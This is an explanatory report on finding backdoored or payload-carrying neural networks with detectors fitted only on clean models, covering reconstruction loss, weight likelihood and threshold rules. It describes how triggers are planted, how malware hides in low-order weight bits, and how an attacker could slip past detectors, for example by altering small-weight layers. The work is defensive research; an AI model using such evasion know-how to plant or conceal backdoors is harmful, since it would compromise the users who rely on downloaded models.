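# Detecting tampered neural networks with anomaly detectors trained only on benign models

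## Tampered networks and what it means to learn only from benign ones

Benign-only detection is a family of methods for finding neural networks that someone has secretly altered. A defender collects networks believed to be clean, computes a number for each, and treats a new network as suspect if its number falls outside the range of the clean ones. The defender needs no examples of attacks to build the detector.

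A neural network consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network performs its task. Microsoft, which published research on altered language models in February 2026, describes weights as large tables of numbers, separate from the code that turns them into answers. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) tested a detection method on networks that ranged from about 200,000 weights, for reading handwritten digits, to about 144 million, for classifying larger images. A programmer can read source code and spot an instruction that should not be there, but nobody can check 144 million numbers that way, so a person who alters some of them has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

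### Why people run networks that others trained

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* that training a good network takes a lot of data, computing power and expertise, and that most users are short of at least one. In their experiments, classifiers trained on half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, labelled 61% of test pictures correctly, compared with 39% for classifiers trained on only 2% of the images.

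Downloading a finished network avoids the need to train one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes the Hugging Face Model Hub as the main global platform since 2019 for sharing networks whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025, and said that over 30% of the Fortune 500 now keep verified accounts there. Several people or groups may have handled a file before a user downloads it. By the company's figures, developers without a tie to any large organisation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and many individuals and small groups compress, adapt and republish networks that somebody else trained.

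The end user of a model usually sees neither the training data nor the training process. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which closes a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet everything it takes from outside. Dishonest publishers are only one of the threats, as they also point to insiders with legitimate access and to badly configured hosting services, where an intruder could modify other people's models.

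### Backdoors and hidden payloads

In this report, a tampered network is a trained network whose weights someone has altered, or whose training someone has corrupted, for a purpose hidden from its user.

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a network and that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The standard example is a traffic sign classifier that works normally until it meets a stop sign with a particular sticker on it, which it classifies as a speed limit sign. Reese and colleagues group the ways to plant a backdoor into three: corrupting the training data, changing the weights directly, and, more rarely, building the backdoor into the network's architecture. A user who checks a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs before adopting it is unlikely to notice a backdoor. Among the digit classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained, the clean ones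 were right 98.47% of the time on ordinary inputs and the ones with a small patch as a trigger were right 98.35% of the time, while the trigger worked in 99.76% of cases.

A hidden payload is data, such as malware, concealed in the bits of the weights. Networks often store each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the rough size, and 23 for a fraction that refines it. In symbols, the value of a weight is

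(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

The network behaves much the same whatever the last bits of the fraction contain, so an attacker can use them to store other data. Gilkarov and Dubin (2023), in *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, grade such tampering by the number of lowest-order bits that the attacker overwrites in each weight. This number, the attack severity X, runs from 1 to 23. Overwriting X bits changes a weight by less than 2^(X − 23) of its own size. This limit is about 0.003% for X = 8 and 0.8% for X = 16, but at X = 23 the weight can almost double. A higher X makes room for more data but also makes the network more likely to visibly stop working, and then nobody would want to use it.

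The two kinds of tampering leave different traces. A backdoor has to change what the network computes for at least some inputs, and the change may be small and spread over many weights. A payload is only stored in the network and plays no role in its answers, and its numerical trace can vary in size. There is therefore no reason to expect a detector that finds one to find the other.

Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem from tampered weights. Some file formats let a program run when the user loads the model, which an attacker can exploit without changing the weights. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran and observed 145,000 models uploaded in spring 2026 and found 41 that took harmful actions, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned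 all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, whose harmful content was stored alongside the weights, not in them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November.

Conventional security tools are the right defence against malicious code, and a format such as SafeTensors, which stores weights and cannot execute anything, prevents much of it by design. Neither measure says anything about the weights. A SafeTensors file can hold a backdoored network as easily as a clean one, because both are just numbers. (Benign-only methods exist for malicious code too. Ali and Case describe a tool called DynaHug that learns which requests clean models make to the operating system while loading. It watches the file's behaviour on the computer and does not examine the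 weights.)

Tampering with the weights themselves is still mostly confined to research. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that TrojAI's detectors, run on models from public repositories, had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Düzgün likewise describes hiding malware in low-order weight bits, a technique that goes back to the 2021 paper *EvilModel*, as laboratory work. The lack of known attacks may partly reflect how hard such tampering is to find. The detection rates in this field therefore come from attacks that researchers carried out themselves, and a defender has to guess how closely real attacks would resemble them.

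### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The detectors covered here assess a whole network. Xu and colleagues call this model-level detection and contrast it with input-level detection, which checks whether a particular input would trigger a backdoor, and dataset-level detection, which looks for corrupted training examples.

A model-level detector computes a score for the network, meant to be higher when the network is tampered with, and flags the network if the score exceeds a threshold. One simple rule puts the threshold at the average benign score plus a fixed margin. Any threshold can fail in two ways, by missing a tampered network or by flagging a benign one. Suppose a defender tests a detector on 100 networks of each sort, with these invented results:

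| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detection rate, which papers also call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of tampered networks that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign networks that it flags, here 10%. Precision is the share of flagged networks that really are tampered, 80 of 90, or 89%. Accuracy counts all correct verdicts, 170 of 200, or 85%. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure,

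F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 84% here.

Precision and F1, unlike the detection rate and the false positive rate, depend on the proportion of tampered networks in the test set. This can make a useless detector look good. A detector that flags every network has a detection rate of 100%, and on a balanced test set its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%. With three tampered networks for every benign one, its F1 rises to 86%.

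Tampered networks are rarer outside the laboratory. Nobody knows what share of public networks have tampered weights, but the rate of malicious code that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, roughly 1 model in 2,500, can stand in for it. At that rate, 40 of every 100,000 networks would be tampered with. The detector in the table would catch 32 of them and raise 9,996 false alarms, for a precision of 0.3%. The false positive rate is probably the first number to look at for anyone who wants to scan a public repository.

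The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates tampered networks from benign ones, without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered network scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If three benign networks score 1, 2 and 4 and two tampered ones score 3 and 5, the tampered network scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and an AUC below 50% means that the score tends to rank benign networks above tampered ones. AUC does not show where to set the threshold, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still do badly in use if its threshold is in the wrong place.

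### Why papers call this "unsupervised"

In machine learning, supervised methods learn from labeled examples and unsupervised methods from unlabeled ones. Papers on tampered networks usually depart from the literal sense of "unsupervised", in which a detector would pick out the odd networks from a set whose status is unknown. Gilkarov and Dubin use the word for a rule that they learn from benign data and then test on benign and malicious data together. In their experiment, they fitted the rule to 70% of the benign networks and tested it on the other 30% and all the attacked networks.

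The method uses no labelled examples of attacks, but every network used for fitting is labelled "benign", and somebody has to vouch for that label. Xu and colleagues use the terms "one-class training" and "novelty detection", which describe this well, though "benign-only" is plainer. In their version, the defender trains the benign networks, called shadow models, on a small set of data known to be clean. A defender who cannot do this must rely on someone else's assurance that a collection of networks is clean. If that assurance is wrong, the detector will treat some tampered networks as normal.

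These studies include tampered networks in the test, because researchers need them to measure a detection rate. If a researcher also uses them to choose the threshold, the detector is no longer benign-only in the strict sense.

### Methods that look similar

*Comparison with a known-good copy.* A user who has the original network, or a trustworthy record of it, can check for tampering without knowing what benign networks look like in general. They can compare the weights directly or compare file hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and for practical purposes any change to the file produces a different one.

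Both checks require access to the file, which the owner of a network running on a remote device may not have. Le Merrer and Trédan designed TamperNN for that case. Before deployment, the owner picks a secret set of inputs, called markers, whose classification is likely to flip if anyone disturbs the weights, and records the network's answers. Later the owner sends the markers to the device and compares. If each marker flips with probability p, independently of the others, then s markers reveal the tampering with probability

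1 − (1 − p)^s.

Seven markers give a 99% chance of detecting tampering if each has a 50% chance of revealing it, but about 460 are needed if each has only a 1% chance, so the choice of markers matters a great deal. On a backdoored digit classifier, about 5% of ordinary test images changed label, compared with about 45% of images made from random pixels.

If the original network always gives the same answer to the same input, TamperNN cannot produce a false positive, because any changed answer proves that the network has changed. But it treats every change as tampering. Le Merrer and Trédan class fine-tuning (further training on new data) and compression as attacks alongside backdoors, although people do both for good reasons. Checking a network against its publisher's copy also won't reveal a backdoor added before release, because the hashes will match. Benign-only detection is for users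 who have no trusted original and want to know whether a network looks suspicious.

Some defences look for an odd part within a single network. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential one, reconstructs a possible trigger for each class the network can report and checks whether one class stands out. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that appear to serve only the backdoor. This is a kind of anomaly detection, but the standard of normality comes from the rest of the same network rather than from a collection of benign networks. Xu and colleagues observe that Neural Cleanse also assumes the trigger leads to a single target class, an assumption that fails if the attacker plants a backdoor in every class.

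A detector trained on attacks may use the same measurements as one trained only on benign networks, but it learns from labelled examples of both benign and tampered networks. Gilkarov and Dubin trained several standard classifiers on benign networks and on copies of them with hidden payloads. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 2,048 benign shadow models and 2,048 backdoored ones, drawing the triggers at random so that the detector would see a wide variety.

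Gilkarov and Dubin nonetheless see a clear advantage in training a detector only on benign networks. Such a detector has not learned any specific attack, so it should transfer to different attacks better than one trained on attack examples.

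## Turning a network into a score

Whether a detector trained only on benign models can detect new attacks depends first on its score. Reducing a network's weights to one number discards nearly all the information in them, and no threshold will catch an attack that leaves that number unchanged. Scores can be computed from the network's outputs on chosen inputs or from how the network has changed since an earlier version, but the simplest ones need only the weights.

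### Autoencoders for network weights

Gilkarov and Dubin's benign-only detector uses reconstruction loss, which comes from research with a different purpose. In *Hyper-Representations*, Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021) wanted to learn from a network's weights alone how well it performs and how it was trained. They flattened each network's weights into one long list and trained an autoencoder on many such lists. The autoencoder's encoder g compresses a list w into fewer numbers, and its decoder h rebuilds the list from them. Training adjusts both to minimize the reconstruction loss, which measures the difference between the rebuilt list h(g(w)) and w.

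On one collection of networks that read handwritten digits, a linear formula applied to the compressed weights accounted for 94.9% of the variation in the networks' accuracy, compared with 81.5% for statistics such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights. It did worse on the learning rate used in training (37.1%). Later work also used the decoder to generate weights for new networks, and *WeightCLIP* (2026) links the compressed weights to the datasets the networks were trained on so that users can search for suitable networks. None of this research was aimed at detecting tampered networks.

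An autoencoder of this kind needs a model zoo to learn from. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) published 27 zoos containing 50,360 image classifiers. Each zoo uses a single architecture and dataset. Most of the networks are tiny, with either about 2,500 or 10,853 weights, though a few zoos contain ResNet-18, a standard image network with over 11 million. Gilkarov and Dubin took their benign networks from this collection. In a follow-up, *Model X-Ray* (2024), they describe two weaknesses of their earlier method. It used about 40,000 models for training, and they had shown it to work only on networks of about 2,000 weights.

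The variety within a zoo determines what a detector will accept as normal. The networks in some zoos differ only in the random seed, which fixes their starting weights, while those in other zoos also differ in their training settings. For digit classifiers, the seed-only zoo had an average accuracy of 91.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, while a zoo with varied settings averaged 79.9% with a standard deviation of 30.7 points. The distances between the weights of pairs of networks had a standard deviation of 4.9 in the seed-only zoo and 66.5 in the varied one. A detector fitted to the varied zoo has to count barely working networks as normal, which makes it easier for a tampered network to pass.

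### Reconstruction loss

To build the score, a defender trains the autoencoder on benign networks only. A new network with weights w₁, …, w_N then goes through the encoder and decoder, which produce rebuilt weights ŵ₁, …, ŵ_N. The score is the average squared difference:

loss = (1/N) × Σⱼ (wⱼ − ŵⱼ)².

The compressed version has too few numbers to capture every possible set of weights, so training uses them for patterns that benign networks share. If a change to the weights breaks those patterns, the encoder discards the change and the decoder cannot reconstruct it. Gilkarov and Dubin therefore expect a higher loss for a network with modified weights.

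A made-up network with four weights shows the calculation. It has one input, two neurons A and B, and one output. Weights w₁ and w₂ lead from the input to A and B, and w₃ and w₄ lead from A and B to the output. Suppose that in benign networks both of A's weights are about three times as large as B's. An autoencoder can use this pattern to compress four weights into one number,

z = (3w₁ + w₂ + 3w₃ + w₄) / 20,

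and rebuild them as (3z, z, 3z, z). A benign network with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3) gives z = 0.2, so the rebuilt weights are (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Each is off by 0.1 and the loss is 0.01. If an attacker raises w₄ from 0.3 to 0.9, z moves only to 0.23, the rebuilt w₄ is off by 0.67, and the loss is more than 12 times as high as before. Other changes to the same network have quite different effects:

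| Network | Weights | Rebuilt weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.0100 |
| w₄ raised to 0.9 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | (0.69, 0.23, 0.69, 0.23) | 0.1255 |
| w₁ lowered to 0.5 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.51, 0.17, 0.51, 0.17) | 0.0055 |
| All weights much larger | (6, 2, 6, 2) | (6, 2, 6, 2) | 0 |
| A and B swapped | (0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.36, 0.12, 0.36, 0.12) | 0.1380 |

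Reconstruction loss measures how well a network fits the benign pattern, and tampering can improve the fit. Lowering w₁, for example, reduces the loss because it happens to bring the network closer to that pattern.

The network with much larger weights is far from anything in the zoo, yet it gets a perfect score. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this can always happen with linear autoencoders such as the one in the example, because they rebuild without error any point on the line or plane they have learned, which extends indefinitely beyond the training data. Their experiments found similar behaviour in non-linear autoencoders, on tables of numbers and on images. They did not study network weights, but the linear proof holds whatever the numbers represent. They also warn that an attacker could aim for these regions. This would be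 harder with a network than with a single image, since the altered network would still have to perform its task.

Swapping neurons A and B in the benign network doesn't change the function it computes, because each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights and only its place in the list changes. But the swapped network still has a higher loss than the tampered one. A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, so a network with two layers of ten neurons has about 13 trillion equivalent versions. To address this, Schürholt and colleagues added reordered copies of each network to the training data. On a collection of toy networks with 100 weights each, this raised one autoencoder's R², the share of variation in unseen networks' weights that it could reconstruct, from 49% to 73%.

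### What gets lost in the error

Autoencoders reconstruct weights only roughly. Across five zoos of digit classifiers, Schürholt and colleagues measured an R² of between 37% and 73% on networks that the autoencoder had not trained on. R² was higher on the training networks. In one zoo, it was 80% on those networks and 37% on the others. A defender who measured normal loss on the training networks would therefore underestimate it, and new benign networks would look suspicious.

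An autoencoder that rebuilds weights imprecisely can miss a hidden payload altogether. An ideal autoencoder would rebuild benign weights perfectly and ignore any tampering. If the overwritten bits and the payload both look random, overwriting all 23 fraction bits of every weight would then give a loss of about 7% of the weights' mean square. Each bit fewer divides the loss by four, which leaves 0.1% at X = 20 and 0.0004% at X = 16. If a real autoencoder's typical error on a weight is larger than the change the overwritten bits can make, the payload's bits will on average fit the rebuilt weight about as well as the original bits did, and the loss will hardly change. This would help explain why Gilkarov and Dubin's benign-only rule beat guessing only at X = 21 or higher.

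The formula also gives the most say to layers with large weights. In Schürholt, Giró-i-Nieto and colleagues (2022), in *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models*, the 2021 autoencoder rebuilt such layers well but more or less ignored layers with small weights, and the rebuilt networks did no better than random guessing. The remedy was to divide each layer's squared error by the variance of that layer's weights, σ²:

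loss = (1/N) × Σ over layers of ‖w − ŵ‖² / σ².

The same adjustment should matter for detection. If one layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and another's 0.01, a one-standard-deviation change adds a hundred times as much to the plain loss in the first layer as in the second. An attacker who changes only layers with small weights could therefore alter them a lot, relative to their size, while barely raising the plain loss.

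A low reconstruction loss does not guarantee that the rebuilt network behaves like the original either. In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on three zoos of 1,200 image classifiers each and found that the rebuilt networks had similar weights to the originals but were much less accurate. They argue that squared error favours coarse features and averages at the expense of fine detail, and that small changes to a network's weights can greatly change its behaviour. Training the autoencoders to also match the original networks' outputs on 256 images made the rebuilt networks far more faithful. A detector that relies on reconstruction loss could miss an effective backdoor, which may need a weight change no larger than the autoencoder's errors on benign networks.

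Computing the score requires the network's weights, which rules out networks available only through an online service. The zoo must also match the network under test. The 2021 autoencoder takes a list of fixed length, and each position must mean the same thing in every network. Gilkarov and Dubin originally hoped to build one detector for all architectures, but that failed, so they built one per architecture. They also used a separate zoo for each image dataset. A benign network trained for another task could easily get a high loss simply because its weights follow different patterns.

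Size used to be another obstacle. The 2021 autoencoders had up to 65 million weights, to handle networks of about 5,000 weights. In *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024) instead cut each network into short pieces and processed them in sequence, which let them work with ResNets of about 12 million weights and with more than one architecture. They also reordered each network's neurons to match a common reference network as closely as possible, which is another way to handle the swapping problem. They tested the method on predicting the properties of networks and generating new ones. It would be an obvious basis for a better detector, but Gilkarov and Dubin's reconstruction-loss results come from the older, small-network setting.

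### Weight likelihood

Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, do without an autoencoder and ask how probable a network's weights are. If people train the same architecture on the same clean data many times, random differences in training will lead to different weights, but presumably within a regular range. A backdoor might push some of the weights outside it. The method has five steps:

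1. Train a number of networks on data known to be clean.
2. Choose a layer and cut its table of weights into vectors, either one per row or one per column.
3. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the shortened vectors. It describes them as a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data.
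5. Compute how probable the vectors of a new network are under this mixture, and flag the network if they are too improbable.

In symbols, a mixture of clusters with shares πₖ, centres μₖ and spreads Σₖ gives a vector x the probability density

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ),

where N is the bell-shaped normal density. Unnervik and Marcel multiply the densities of all the vectors in the layer, which assumes that the vectors are independent. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a score that is higher for stranger networks:

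score = −Σⱼ log p(xⱼ).

The experiment used FaceNet, a face recognition network, and a dataset of 494,414 pictures of 10,575 people. It included 30 clean networks and 22 with a backdoor that makes the network mistake one specific person for another when the picture contains a trigger, such as a flower or a small white square. The backdoored networks formed two sets of 11, one mainly varying the trigger itself and the other its location. The mixture was fitted to 18 of the clean networks and tested on the other 12 and the backdoored ones. PCA reduced the chosen layer's 512 × 1,792 weights to vectors of 76 or 297 numbers, depending on the direction of the cut. The AUC was 100% for both sets of backdoors and both cuts, so every backdoored network was less probable under the mixture than every clean test network.

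The result is perfect, but the test was very small. Unnervik and Marcel had too few networks to hold some back for setting a threshold, so they did not set one. Even if they had fixed a threshold in advance and it had passed all 12 clean test networks, the true false positive rate could still have been as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. That would be far too high for someone scanning a public repository.

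The set-up also made detection easier than usual. All 52 networks started from the same pretrained weights, and training changed only the last two layers, including the one the detector examined. Unnervik and Marcel acknowledge that in practice a defender does not know which layer to examine. When they compared different numbers of clusters, the best fit had exactly as many clusters as one network has vectors, 1,792 with one cut and 512 with the other. They take this as a sign that training produces similar weights whatever the seed. The shared starting point seems a simpler explanation, since each vector would have stayed near its pretrained value in every network and so formed its own cluster. If so, the detector was doing something close to comparing a network with a known-good copy.

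The training procedure also put extra emphasis on the impostor's and the victim's pictures. A clean network has no impostor or victim, so the detector may have partly picked up this emphasis rather than the backdoor. The experiment does show that adding a backdoor by fine-tuning can leave a clear mark on a network's last layers, but it provides little evidence about networks trained from scratch or backdoors elsewhere in the network.

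The method needs the weights, the same architecture, the clean training data and enough computing power to train a collection of networks. The score doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so swapping neurons doesn't affect it unless the swap also rearranges the numbers inside each vector. The method would probably miss most hidden payloads, because overwriting low-order bits changes a weight by much less than the normal variation between clean networks.

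Reese and colleagues describe much simpler summaries of the weights, including the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each table of weights, histograms of the values, and singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. None of these change when neurons swap places, but an attack can leave them all looking ordinary. According to *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), the traces that backdoors leave in the last layer may vary with the architecture, the data and the attack.

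A backdoor that hardly changes the weights is difficult to detect with any score of this kind. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model answers questions about another network's weights, such as how large they are in one part of it, and the answers add up to a score. A typical clean network scored −55.5 and an easily detected backdoored one scored +93.5. The backdoored network that was hardest to detect scored −56.5, slightly more normal than the clean one.

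### The gradient on an all-zero input

Gilkarov and Dubin also tried the gradient, a feature that depends on how a network processes an input. It measures, for each weight, how much the network's error would change if that weight moved slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but Gilkarov and Dubin only compute one, on an all-zero input, and leave the weights unchanged. Benign networks from the same zoo should produce similar gradients, and a network with modified weights may not. The defender needs the weights, the architecture and a way to compute the error, but no images.

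With the all-zero input, an attacker could rewrite every first-layer weight in an ordinary layered network without changing the gradient of any weight or bias. The gradient for a weight is the signal entering it multiplied by an error signal that comes back from the output. In the first layer the entering signal is the input itself, so the gradient is zero for all of that layer's weights. Those weights also don't affect the rest of the calculation, because they only multiply zeros. If the activation function turns zero into zero, only the biases, constants that each neuron adds to its input, can produce a nonzero signal. The four-weight network above has no biases, so with such an activation function its whole gradient would be zero.

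Tampering in later layers can show up only to the extent that it changes how the network processes a blank input. A blank input doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so neurons that respond only to the trigger may contribute little or nothing. A payload spread over all the weights is more likely to show up, if it alters enough of the higher bits.

A gradient has one number for every weight, so a defender would have to reduce it to a single number to use it as a score, for example by measuring its distance from the average benign gradient. Gilkarov and Dubin instead gave the gradients only to the classifiers that they trained on attacks.

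## Setting a threshold from benign scores alone

A benign-only detector flags a network as tampered when its anomaly score passes a threshold, which the defender has to choose without knowing how tampered networks score. The defender can use benign scores to estimate how many clean networks a threshold would flag, but not how many attacks it would catch. The rules in this section therefore all set the threshold to control false alarms.

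The rules are easiest to compare on a concrete case. Suppose a defender has measured these reconstruction losses on 20 benign networks (the numbers are invented):

0.82, 0.86, 0.89, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.04, 1.05, 1.07, 1.09, 1.11, 1.14, 1.18, 1.70

The scores have a mean of 1.035 and a standard deviation of 0.182. The last network is an outlier because the autoencoder reconstructs it badly even though it is benign, perhaps because the network's training went wrong.

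### The mean-plus-epsilon rule

Gilkarov and Dubin take the average loss L of n benign networks and add a fixed spacer, ε:

threshold = (1/n) × Σᵢ Lᵢ + ε.

The detector flags only losses above the threshold ε, so unusually low ones pass. A search over a preset range sets ε to the value with the best classification score on the benign training data.

This procedure can't find a good ε. On benign data the only correct verdict is a pass, and raising ε can only turn flags into passes. Accuracy therefore never falls as ε grows, and the largest value in the range always comes first or ties for first. F1 is no help either. With no tampered networks in the data there is nothing to detect, so F1 is zero or undefined whatever the value of ε. On the 20 losses, accuracy changes as follows:

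| ε | Threshold | Benign networks flagged | Accuracy on benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.035 | 8 of 20 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.135 | 3 of 20 | 85% |
| 0.2 | 1.235 | 1 of 20 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.535 | 1 of 20 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 1.735 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 11.035 | 0 of 20 | 100% |

The range of candidate thresholds and the rule for breaking ties in effect determine which threshold is chosen. If the range stops at 0.5, every value from 0.2 up ties for best. If it extends to 10, every value from 0.7 up ties, including some that would let almost any attack through.

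Very small values of ε have the opposite problem, because they put the threshold close to the mean benign loss and flag too many benign models. If benign losses are symmetric around their mean, a threshold at the mean flags half of the benign models. A long upper tail raises the mean, so the threshold flags slightly fewer, but still a large share.

ε is also measured in the units of the loss, so a spacer of 0.2 is large in a zoo where losses vary by 0.05 and negligible in one where they vary by 5. A defender could avoid both problems by choosing an acceptable false positive rate and then taking the smallest ε that meets it. The other rules do roughly this, and differ mainly in their assumptions about benign scores.

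### Standard deviations

The most familiar alternative measures the margin in standard deviations:

threshold = mean + k × standard deviation.

The false positive rate then depends on k and on the shape of the distribution. If benign scores are Gaussian, 0.135% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, a figure that the website Statistics By Jim gives with the warning that it may not hold for other distributions. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, justify a cutoff of this kind with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean μ and standard deviation σ:

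P(score − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

| k | False positives if scores are Gaussian | Upper limit for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 5.9% |

The two columns are far apart because Cantelli's inequality covers the worst case. At k = 3, the worst case is a population in which a tenth of the benign networks share one high score and the rest share one low score. A model zoo in which a tenth of the networks failed to train could come close to this. Ordinary skew also raises the false positive rate, but by less. If the logarithm of the loss is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 1.5% of benign networks exceed the three-sigma cutoff, more than ten times the Gaussian figure.

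To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1% without assuming a shape for the score distribution, a defender needs k of about 10, which would let most attacks through. Even that guarantee requires the true mean and standard deviation, and a defender has only estimates. Hallaji and colleagues accept this and treat the inequality as support for the form of their rule, not as a guarantee of its error rate. Even when scores are Gaussian, a three-sigma rule estimated from 20 benign networks flags about 0.4% of new benign scores on average, three times the rate with the true mean and standard deviation.

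### Quantiles and conformal p-values

A defender can set the threshold using the ranking of the benign scores instead of their mean and standard deviation. The simplest version uses an empirical quantile, such as the value that 95% of the benign scores do not exceed. In the list above, this is 1.18, the 19th-lowest of the 20 losses. But this threshold flags more than 5% of new benign networks on average. A new benign network's loss is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in a ranking with the other 20, and it exceeds the threshold if it takes either of the top two places, so the chance of a flag is 2 in 21, or 9.5%.

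Conformal methods correct for this. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study them for outlier detection in general. For a score that is higher for stranger networks, the p-value of a new network is

p = (1 + number of benign scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The defender flags the network if p is no greater than a chosen level α. The false positive rate is then at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the new benign network comes from the same source as the n benign ones.

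The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). With 20 benign networks, this is 1 in 21, or 4.8%, and a network gets it only if it scores above all 20, so a defender who sets α to 1% will never flag anything. Guaranteeing a false positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 benign networks, and 0.1% requires 999. The three-sigma rule gives a nominal rate of 0.13% with just 20 networks, but it assumes that the upper tail is Gaussian, and 20 scores are too few to test that properly.

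An autoencoder's reconstruction loss is lower on the networks it was trained on than on other benign networks, so the threshold has to be set on benign networks held out from training. Bates and colleagues split the clean data, fit the scoring function on one part, and calibrate the threshold on the other.

Bates and colleagues also stress that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. That is a weak guarantee for a defender who has one set and scans thousands of networks with it. If the threshold is the highest of 20 benign scores, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds q is (1 − q)²⁰, so about one defender in eight would get a threshold that flags more than 10% of benign networks. A defender needs 99 networks for the highest benign score to give an average rate of 1%, but 299 to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. Bates and colleagues construct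 stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, though these lead to fewer detections.

### Several scores at once

Some detectors compute several numbers for each network. A defender can combine them into one with the squared Mahalanobis distance from the benign average,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of scores, μ the average benign list and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each score varies and how the scores vary together. If benign scores are jointly Gaussian, D² follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are scores, and the threshold is a high quantile of that distribution.

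The distance can reveal an unusual combination of scores even when each score looks normal. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.9 in benign networks. A network that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.4, but one that is 1.5 above on the first and 1.5 below on the second has a D² of 45, far above the 99.9% cutoff of 13.8.

The weak point is the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. With ten scores per network and 15 benign networks, a defender who uses the ordinary estimates and the 99.9% chi-square cutoff would flag about half of all new benign networks instead of the intended 0.1%. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) uses this cutoff with only 15 clean training runs, after stabilising the matrix with shrinkage, a standard correction.

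### The rules compared on one list

The next table gives the threshold each rule sets on the 20 invented losses, with and without the outlier. With a single score, the chi-square rule is equivalent to cutoffs 3.29 standard deviations above and below the mean. The table shows the upper cutoff.

| Rule | All 20 losses | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean + 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Mean + 0.7 | 1.74 | 1.70 |
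| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 1.40 | 1.19 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Cantelli, at most 5% (k = 4.36) | 1.83 | 1.42 |
| Conformal, α = 10% | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Conformal, α = 5% | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| Chi-square, 99.9% | 1.63 | 1.31 |

With the outlier in the list, only three of the eight rules flag a suspect network whose loss is 1.45, well above the 19 ordinary losses. Seven flag it if the outlier is removed. Including or excluding one benign network out of 20 therefore affects the result about as much as the choice of rule.

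The outlier nearly doubles the standard deviation, so it moves every threshold that depends on the standard deviation. The conformal threshold at α = 10% barely changes because it depends on the outlier's rank, not its size. If the last loss were 17.0 instead of 1.70, that threshold would still be 1.18, while the three-sigma threshold would rise to 12.5. At α = 5%, however, the conformal threshold equals the outlier's loss.

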